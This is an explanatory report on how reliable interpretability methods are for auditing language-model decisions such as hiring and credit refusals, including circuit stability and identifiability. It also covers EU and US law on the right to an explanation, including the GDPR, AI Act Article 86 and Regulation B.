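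They tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured necessity, which is how much of the task's performance the model loses when they patch the circuit, and specificity, which subtracts the damage to other tasks. The scores below average over circuit sizes and give extra weight to small circuits. Higher is better:

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
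|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The top row overstates JuntaLearner's performance because it uses whichever settings scored best on each measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than patching heads one at a time. Its clearer advantage was speed on the largest model, where the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

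Starting with large groups of heads improved all three measures in every model, compared with training on single heads throughout. Witnesses helped less consistently. Pinning all the eligible ones made every measure worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, while in Qwen3-1.7B it improved specificity but worsened necessity and faithfulness. These experiments covered only attention heads, so they don't show how often feed-forward blocks compensate for each other.

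An auditor who suspects compensation can damage several plausible routes together, such as the states at the candidate's name and at her email address, and compare the joint effect with the effect of damaging each one alone. If the joint effect is much larger, at least one route was compensating for damage to another.

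## Would a second investigator find the same explanation?

How closely two auditors of the same rejection agree depends on what they report. In the invented hiring example, copying one layer-20 state from the Yes run into the No run raised the logit difference by 1.3. A second auditor with the same weights, applications and patch will also get 1.3, apart from rounding. If they report the average effect of that patch over many applications, their figures will differ a little because each tested a different sample. If they report a circuit, they may name largely different components even though neither made a mistake.

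### From one run to an average to a circuit

Write $S(e,x,x')$ for the change in the output when an investigator runs the model on input $x$ but gives edge $e$ the value it has on a corrupted input $x'$. She can compute this exactly. Usually she wants the average over all the inputs she cares about,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[S(e,x,x')\big]$$

and she has to estimate that from a sample. To get a circuit, she then applies a rule that keeps some edges and drops others according to their estimated averages.

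Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But a search has to apply a cutoff to thousands of edges. If the last edge it keeps has an average effect of 0.100 and thirty others have averages between 0.095 and 0.105, which of them end up in the circuit depends largely on chance.

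Méloux and colleagues repeated whole searches on three tasks: the John and Mary sentences, verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. They used GPT-2 small and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they made 100 bootstrap resamples, new datasets drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. They also tried new prompts of the same kind and reworded prompts.

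They measured agreement between two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ by the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 10 edges with 6 in common have 14 different edges between them, so $J = 6/14 \approx 0.43$. Identical circuits score 1. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives a different answer from the full model. Averaged over models and tasks, the results were:

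| What changed between searches | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, resampled | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The order of the rows is odd, because resampling is supposed to imitate the variation an investigator would see with fresh prompts. The circuits found by two auditors who each collected their own prompts might therefore have an index closer to 0.79 than to 0.56. The last row is hard to compare with the others because Méloux and colleagues did not reword the verb-agreement prompts. Circuits varied more in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to audit a larger model.

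### Different settings, different circuits

Méloux and colleagues also compared seven combinations of search settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the year task, one combination gave a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10. Both searches used integrated gradients with blended inputs but differed in how they combined an edge's scores across prompts and in what they substituted for its normal value. The two circuits shared three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. They matched the model's answers about equally well, with errors of 19% and 20%, so an investigator who had found only one would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed.

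The lowest overlap, 0.071, came from the John and Mary task, where two circuits of 6 and 9 edges shared only one edge. This is weaker evidence, because both circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and two failed searches can easily fail in different ways. In the verb agreement task, the circuits overlapped fairly well with the most typical one, with indices from 0.53 to 0.96, but their errors were between 73% and 76%. So two auditors can agree on a circuit that describes the model badly.

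When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise in GPT-2 small, the circuit they found also changed with the amount of noise, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. They treat a different amount of noise as a different question, since the components that respond to a slight disturbance may not be those that respond to a large one. An auditor who swaps names instead of adding noise must still choose which names to use.

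Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index over at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8. This seems sensible, though the index counts every edge equally. A circuit with a few strong edges that appear in every search and many weak ones that appear in only some would still score low.

### Two routes that each suffice

More data would reduce disagreement caused by sampling, but some disagreement would remain even with unlimited data because several explanations fit the evidence equally well. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the available evidence as well. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that unstable circuits are consistent with a lack of identifiability but don't prove it.

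*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network takes an input of 0 or 1, copies it to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, the investigator keeps its components and sets the others to zero. Setting a component outside the circuit to 1 therefore does nothing to the circuit's output:

| Test | Full network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
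|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all match the network's output perfectly. An investigator who chooses the smallest circuit would reject the one with both components, which is the correct one. Simplicity also can't decide between A and B, because the network treats them identically. Intervening on A and B separately identifies the correct circuit, because only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

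In a hiring model, A and B could be the states at the candidate's name and at her email address. One auditor might report that the name's effect runs through A and another that it runs through B, and both circuits would pass the usual test. Until someone runs the extra interventions, the correct report is that either route is enough.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises the example by scoring an explanation $e$ on a set of questions about the model:

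$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[D\big(\text{model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\Big]$$

Here each $q$ is a question such as "what is the output if A is set to 1?", and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest $L$. If some candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect candidates but never enlarge it. In a large model, it is hard to know which questions to add, because backup routes may be active on only some inputs.

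An exhaustive search is possible in very small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as the stability study, reports one for networks that compute logical functions. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits reproduced the network perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their variables. Each algorithm matched perfectly in more than one place.

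Explanations of the same network don't always conflict, since one may describe individual neurons and another the overall strategy. Méloux, Portet and their co-authors therefore counted explanations as incompatible only if they had the same purpose and level of detail but named different algorithms or locations. It is unclear how far the result applies to language models, which have far more room for redundancy but also far more behaviour that an explanation must match.

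### Can any algorithm be found in any network?

Interchange interventions ask more of an explanation, because the investigator has to predict how the output changes when she swaps part of a hidden state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a linear map to decide which part to swap. Some researchers have allowed curved maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that meets these conditions:

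- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof relies on each hidden state uniquely identifying the input that produced it. A flexible enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network. The theorem establishes that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

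Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They tested a simple algorithm on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even when the weights were random. A random network can't do this task, so the theorem doesn't cover these cases. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

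The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that it had memorised names. In another task, accuracy for one of three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% with every map tested, probably because even the flexible map was too small. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability.

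Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but then the conclusion depends on the assumption that the model stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. An auditor who uses a nonlinear map to find a variable for "meets the experience requirement" should at least test it on occupations excluded from its training data and try the same map on a network with random weights.

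### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar failures from research on neural networks, where several methods return convincing explanations for networks with random weights. The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on random versions of the network as well. Let $T$ be the score of the explanation on the real model, such as a classifier's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and let $T_b$ be its score on random version $b$ out of $B$. The p-value is

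$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions with } T_b \ge T}{B+1}$$

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to reach the usual 5% level.

The paper applies the test to classifiers that try to read information from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model from Google. Classifiers for whether a film review was positive easily beat random guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT, although the gap widened in the later layers. Classifiers for parts of speech did significantly better than this baseline only in the middle layers. The randomised networks had learned nothing about films or grammar, but some of the information already in the words survived a pass through their layers. Comparing a classifier with random guessing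 therefore credits the network's training with information that was already in the input.

A model with random weights is a weak baseline for a hiring audit, because nobody doubts that a trained model reads applications better than a random one. For a more relevant comparison, the auditor could shuffle the race labels on her texts, derive a "race" direction from the shuffled labels and measure how much it shifts the hiring decisions. If it shifts them as much as the real direction does, she has little evidence that the real direction represents race. This kind of test can expose a false discovery, but it can't show which of two circuits is the better explanation when both outperform the random versions.

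### Saying what the evidence fixes

Researchers should be explicit about such gaps, according to two position papers from 2026. Joshi and colleagues want authors to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. The explanations an investigator can distinguish depend on the tests she can run. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

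Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a convention from economics. Under this convention, researchers who make a causal claim should say so in the abstract and name the strategy that supports it. They should also list their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu list three common assumptions for activation patching, none of which a large patch effect tests: the chosen components include every route that matters, the patch does not activate a normally inactive route, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question.

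Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They chose the papers by hand, and one person judged them. A larger check of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but its two reviewers read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether the full texts had one. We can conclude that the practice is uncommon, but not how uncommon.

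In the invented hiring example, a careful statement might read, "For these two applications, copying the layer-20 state at the last token of the name raised the No run's logit difference by 1.3. We infer that this state normally carries part of the name's effect, assuming that the patch did not activate a normally inactive route. We have not ruled out other routes or shown that the effect is typical of other applicants." This is less satisfying than a claim to have found the model's bias circuit, but a second auditor could check every part of it.

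### Exact for one run, uncertain beyond it

Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They mean claims about what a model would have output under an intervention that nobody observed. This is consistent with the exact result for a single patch, because an auditor who runs a patch observes its result. In their example, a model complied with a harmful request. They accept that the right evidence can support the claim that a particular change to the hidden state would have made the model refuse on that run, but they do not accept that the same change would work on other prompts.

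Translating the patch into ordinary language is harder. Anyone with the weights can check the arithmetic behind "With this state replaced, the logit difference would have been 0.9." But "The model would have accepted her if it had not taken her race into account" involves a concept. To support it, the auditor has to show that the replaced numbers represent race and little else, and decide what the later layers should hold fixed. Repeating the run wouldn't help with either task. The auditor needs examples in which someone has deliberately varied race while keeping the other details the same, which is presumably the kind of supervision Joshi and colleagues have in mind.

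*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a related distinction. A component's indirect effect is identifiable because the model and the intervention are fully specified, but the claim that the component is *the* location of the mechanism is not identifiable, because other routes may also be sufficient.

### What if the method simply works?

In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for judging interpretability research by measurable results. They proposed that researchers choose a task on which success would mean progress towards their real goal, and test whether a method improves performance on it. If it does, in their view, the researchers don't need to prove that they have found the one true mechanism.

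This is a good defence of many uses of these methods. A firm that wants a smaller racial gap can adopt the edit that Karvonen and Marks tested without knowing which circuit produced the bias, because it can measure the gap before and after. Lin and Liu accept this too, and exempt papers that describe what a method achieves without making causal claims.

But success on the measured task doesn't show that the method will work elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues point to classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which did well on their original data and failed when the data changed. If several internal explanations account for the success equally well, they may still predict different results for a new prompt or group of applicants, and the original measurement can't be used to choose between them. The firm can deal with part of this problem by measuring again whenever it changes the prompt.

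An edit's measured success is also weak evidence for an explanation of why it worked, as Wang and Veitch showed by editing random attention heads. A developer who only wants a more truthful model can use whichever edit works, but she can't infer from the improvement where the model represents truth.

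## What must a legally adequate explanation contain, and which method can supply it?

Laws that entitle people to an explanation mostly concern the data and criteria behind a decision. Two auditors can trace the same refusal to different circuits in the model without either making a mistake, but a court will rarely need them to agree. Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who is asking for it. A person refused by a bank needs reasons she can understand and dispute. The bank's staff need to know how to interpret the system's output and when to overrule it. A regulator or auditor needs evidence to check the claims of the bank and the model's provider.

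### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

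Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

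The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, so that she can understand which data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If the score CK received differs from the one behind the refusal, the company must also explain the difference.

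By the same reasoning, a causal trace would not be an adequate explanation for CK. A map of the hidden states through which her address affected a score might be accurate, but it would be no more useful to her than a formula. A language model's self-explanation is short and readable, but it may not describe what the system "actually applied" and may, for example, leave out a name that changed the decision. The Court did not consider language models, but a company that passes on a self-explanation without checking it risks giving the applicant a false account.

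### Does the ruling require counterfactuals?

In one paragraph of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union comes close to endorsing counterfactual queries. It held that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This wording permits, but does not require, an explanation similar to the kind Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

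The ruling's paragraph on counterfactuals is limited to profiling like CK's, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Under it, the national court may accept a counterfactual as a sufficient explanation, but a company can also comply without offering one, and offering one doesn't guarantee compliance. If a bank tells an applicant only that another €200 of monthly income would have changed the result, she doesn't learn that it also used her address. The bank still has to tell her which data it used, which it can find in its own records.

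The Court's wording also suggests that one example is not enough. "With €200 more, you would have passed" describes one point at which the result changes, whereas the Court referred to the *extent* to which different data would matter. The bank could come closer by testing several income levels, then changing each of the other factors in turn. These fixed-change queries fit the Court's wording better than the other methods do, provided that the bank runs them on the same version of the system that assessed the applicant. The bank can't rely on asking the model which edit would change the result, because the small edits that models propose often fail to change their answers.

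Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that in such cases the company must give the allegedly protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the applicant may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR. An authority could therefore examine technical evidence that the applicant never sees, perhaps including a causal trace, though the judgment does not require a company to produce one.

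### When a person signs the refusal

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The Court partly blocked this tactic in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. But if a loan officer gives substantial weight to other evidence, the rule may not cover the applicant.

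Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider in this respect, because its right to an explanation can apply even when a human takes part in the decision. Under the current text, reproduced in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right arises when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems are those listed in Annex III, which covers hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring, among other uses, except for safety components of critical infrastructure.

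The person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's "main elements". EU or national law may create exceptions. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR will usually govern fully automated refusals. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in public life, published an opinion arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. This is plausible for automated refusals, but Article 86 could make more difference where a recruiter reads a model's ranking and then decides for herself.

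BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording doesn't guarantee this, but a recital to the Act supports the reading by describing explanations as a basis for people to exercise their rights. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties of their own, and Article 86 itself requires neither counterfactuals nor any account of a model's internals.

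Much of the evidence for an Article 86 explanation lies outside the model. To describe the system's role, a bank needs to know whether a low score triggers an automatic refusal, whether the loan officer saw the score and how often officers overrule it. The bank can find this in its procedures and records. Counterfactual queries can help explain the main elements of the decision by showing which facts changed the model's output, but the officer has to supply her own reasons.

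A bank cannot avoid the high-risk label by adding a human officer to the decision process. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines its classification, whether or not a human is involved. Several systems whose joint output influences a decision count as one. Systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, are exempt, and providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. However, the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring systems do.

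### Which dates moved in 2026

The EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appears in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the old and new dates for high-risk systems. The other dates in this table follow from the Act's general start date, which did not move:

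| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

*Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian Sozialministerium, gives August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. That date is still formally correct. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as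 high-risk is in the postponed part.

Article 111 also exempts companies from the Act's high-risk rules for systems that were on the market before Chapter III began to apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. If the relevant date for credit and hiring is 2 December 2027, every such system now in use qualifies for the exemption. The most likely reading is that Article 86 is in force but gives today's applicants nothing they can rely on. A bank that keeps an old system unchanged may owe no explanation under Article 86 even after 2027, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists, but a court would have to decide.

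Borrowers can also rely on the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. It lets a consumer request human intervention if the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a loan officer also takes part. Human intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review of the decision.

The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

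### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. The regulation's official interpretation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose any credit score it used and the key factors behind that score.

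A refused applicant has no right to a counterfactual under these rules. The lender can give "length of employment" as a reason without telling her how long would have been enough. But it must identify the principal reasons for the refusal, and the official interpretation accepts several methods of doing this for scoring systems. For example, the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

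This method suits a scorecard that assigns points to each factor, but a language model doesn't do that, so the lender needs another way to rank the factors. It could use a set of fixed-change queries, replacing each of the applicant's values in turn with the average among people who only just passed, then rerunning the model to see which replacement raises the score most. The lender should also change factors in pairs, in case a short job history and a missed payment are each enough for a refusal.

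In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders must give accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are. Ticking the closest box on a sample form is not enough, it said, if the box misstates the reason. The Bureau withdrew much of its guidance, 67 documents in all, in May 2025. Lenders are therefore safer relying on the statute and Regulation B, which impose the same duty with or without a circular.

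### What the bank's staff have to understand

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act cover high-risk systems and apply to credit and hiring from December 2027. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations that use them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it.

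Annex IV, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires more of the technical documentation, including the system's general logic, its main design choices, the relevance of its parameters and the measures that help users interpret its output. The provider must also include signed and dated test reports and describe how it tested for potentially discriminatory impacts. No particular method is mandatory. A provider could probably describe the "relevance of the different parameters" without tracing any individual decision, because that requirement appears among the design specifications.

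For a loan officer, the most useful information is about the model's behaviour. She should know how much the score varies when the bank submits the same application twice, how much irregular income changes it, and which facts the model is never given. Repeated runs and fixed-change queries can show the first two, and the system's specification shows the third. Training could then test whether she can predict what the model will do with a slightly different application. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured something similar when they gave observers a model's explanation.

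In that study, every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, so self-explanations may be worth showing to the officer. But they could also lead officers to rely too readily on the system's output, a risk that Article 14 specifically mentions. A fluent paragraph about irregular income could persuade an officer to accept a score that has little to do with income. If the bank shows these explanations, it should measure how often they lead officers to the wrong prediction as well as how often they help.

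### What regulators and auditors can ask for

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, which the Court of Justice of the European Union sets out in its judgment, data-protection authorities can already obtain all the information they need for their tasks from the organisation that decides how to use the data and from companies that process it on its behalf. This might include test results or even model weights where necessary. A bank that rents its model has no weights to hand over, so the authority would have to ask the provider for them.

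The Commission has separate powers over providers of general-purpose models, the models on which many other systems run. Enforcement of these providers' obligations formally began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern the provider's own duties and large-scale risks, and don't give a borrower who was refused a loan the right to have that decision traced.

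The AI Act's most direct reference to white-box access is in Annex VII, which covers checks by notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some high-risk systems. A notified body could run a causal trace if it had access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, but it can obtain that access only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The Act also lets providers of credit and hiring systems assess their own compliance without a notified body, so the clearest legal basis for examining weights is unavailable for the decisions considered here.

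American hiring laws focus on outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary. For each sex, racial and ethnic group, the auditor calculates

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

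If a tool selects 30% of White applicants and 24% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.8. This ratio is evidence only of association. The law normally calls for data on real applicants, although auditors may use test data when there are too few. It doesn't require a paired audit or set a minimum impact ratio.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring and other employment decisions. Employers must also give notice when they use AI in these decisions. The amendment doesn't require a bias audit, though employers have good reason to run one to check whether they comply. It also prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. A fixed-change query can test whether the zip code affects the decision, but the employer would need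 data on where different groups live to judge whether the zip code works as a proxy.

Measuring selection rates by ethnicity requires sensitive data about real people, which has made it difficult for European auditors. The Omnibus made this easier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it allows, but does not require, providers and users of any AI system to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, subject to safeguards. Paired prompts largely avoid the problem because the auditor chooses the names and does not need to know any applicant's ethnicity.

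### One refused loan

Suppose a European bank has a language model read each loan application, along with three months of bank statements, and give it a score from 0 to 100. The bank approves applications that score 70 or more, refuses those below 50 and sends the rest to a loan officer. An applicant who wants €15,000 scores 62. The officer phones her employer, learns that her contract ends in four months and refuses the loan. Afterwards the bank reruns the model with one change at a time. All the numbers are invented:

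| Change | Model's score | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | The officer refuses |
| €300 more monthly income | 71 | Automatic approval |
| One missed payment removed | 66 | The officer decides, result unknown |
| Permanent contract | 62 | The officer decides, and says she would have approved |

The model never saw the contract, so making it permanent would not change the score. An explanation based on the model alone would therefore leave out the officer's reason for refusing. The income counterfactual is true of the bank's whole procedure, since another €300 would have secured the loan without the officer reviewing it, but the applicant's income was not why the officer refused. Removing the missed payment is harder to interpret, because the application would still go to the officer and rerunning the model cannot show what she would have decided.

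The difference is easier to see if we write the whole procedure as

$$\text{decision} = g\big(f(x),\,x,\,z\big)$$

where $x$ is the application, $f(x)$ is the model's score, $z$ is what the officer learned by phone, and $g$ covers the bank's thresholds and the officer's judgement. A counterfactual query on the model compares $f(x)$ with $f(x')$ for an edited application $x'$. The applicant wants to know how $g$ would have come out, and nobody can rerun the officer. Even the officer's own answer about the permanent contract is a self-explanation, with no second run to check it.

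The score may also have influenced the officer indirectly. If she had seen a 68, she might not have phoned the employer. To test for this, the bank could randomly raise or lower the scores on comparable applications and show them to different officers, using old files so that nobody loses a loan. The bank would learn the average effect of the score on officers, but not what this officer would have done.

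The bank can tell the applicant that the score placed her in the middle band, which data the model used, and that an officer refused the loan because her contract was about to end. It could add that another €300 a month would have led to automatic approval. In the United States, Regulation B's official interpretation requires the reasons to come from both stages when an application falls into a middle band and then fails human review. In the EU, it is doubtful that the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, because the officer relied on something other than the score. The Consumer Credit Directive will cover such an assessment from 20 November because the assessment involves automated processing.

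To give that explanation honestly, the bank needs the exact application, the model version and the reason the officer recorded at the time. It should also rerun the unedited application a few times. If the score varies between 58 and 72, the applicant might have been approved on another attempt, and a precise claim about €300 would be misleading. If the model's written summary gives irregular income as the reason, the bank should even out the income in the statements, keep the total the same and rerun the model before repeating that reason to the applicant.

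An auditor could test the model with thousands of paired applications that differ only in the name. She should check whether the name moves applicants across a threshold, as well as measure the average gap in scores. If a foreign-sounding name lowers the score by 3 points, an applicant who would have scored 71 loses automatic approval and must go through an officer's review, while one who would have scored 65 stays in the middle band. With access to the model's weights, the auditor could also trace where in the model the name has its effect. This might help an engineer remove the effect, but none of these laws requires the bank to commission such a trace.

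She would then need the officers' records. Even if the model treated every name alike, officers might phone employers more often for some groups than for others, and she could learn that only from the bank's real decisions.

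## What would it take to run these checks as routine oversight?

A bank can rerun one disputed loan application in an afternoon. Routine oversight requires checking a share of all decisions, year after year, as the models change, and producing results that people outside the bank can verify. No law on explanations requires a causal trace, so anyone who wants traces included has to argue for them on other grounds.

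Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that testing a model's behaviour can't establish whether it reached its answers for acceptable reasons. They wrote the paper at Lexsi Labs, a company whose staff also publish explanation tools. They argue that auditors, certification bodies, insurers and corporate buyers need reproducible causal evidence, which interventions on hidden states could supply. An auditor could trace a decision to a pathway in the model, a certification body could repeat standard interventions on each new version, and an insurer could base its premiums on how robust the safety-critical circuits are.

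Most of this would not be an overlay, because Sengupta and colleagues want developers to train models differently. The models would have separable parts and fewer units that respond to several unrelated things. They would also have "audit hooks", which keep a permanent record of internal states for outsiders to inspect. A bank that rents a finished model can't add most of these features itself. Parts of the proposal already exist in research:

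| Part of the proposal | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patching and circuit searches | Researchers use them, mostly on open models |
| Benchmarks for these methods | MIB exists, but not for tasks such as hiring or credit |
| Recording hidden states | Possible in open models; permanent logs for auditors are a proposal |
| Models trained to be easy to inspect | Early research |
| Certificates, insurance and purchase contracts that rely on circuits | Proposal |

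Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't exist at scale, and suggest starting with pilot audits of medium-sized open models. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny. Certification seems the most doubtful part of the plan. Repeated searches on a single model can return different circuits, so a certification body that expected the same circuit in every version might reject a harmless update. The body would do better to specify an intervention and check that its effect stays the same across versions.

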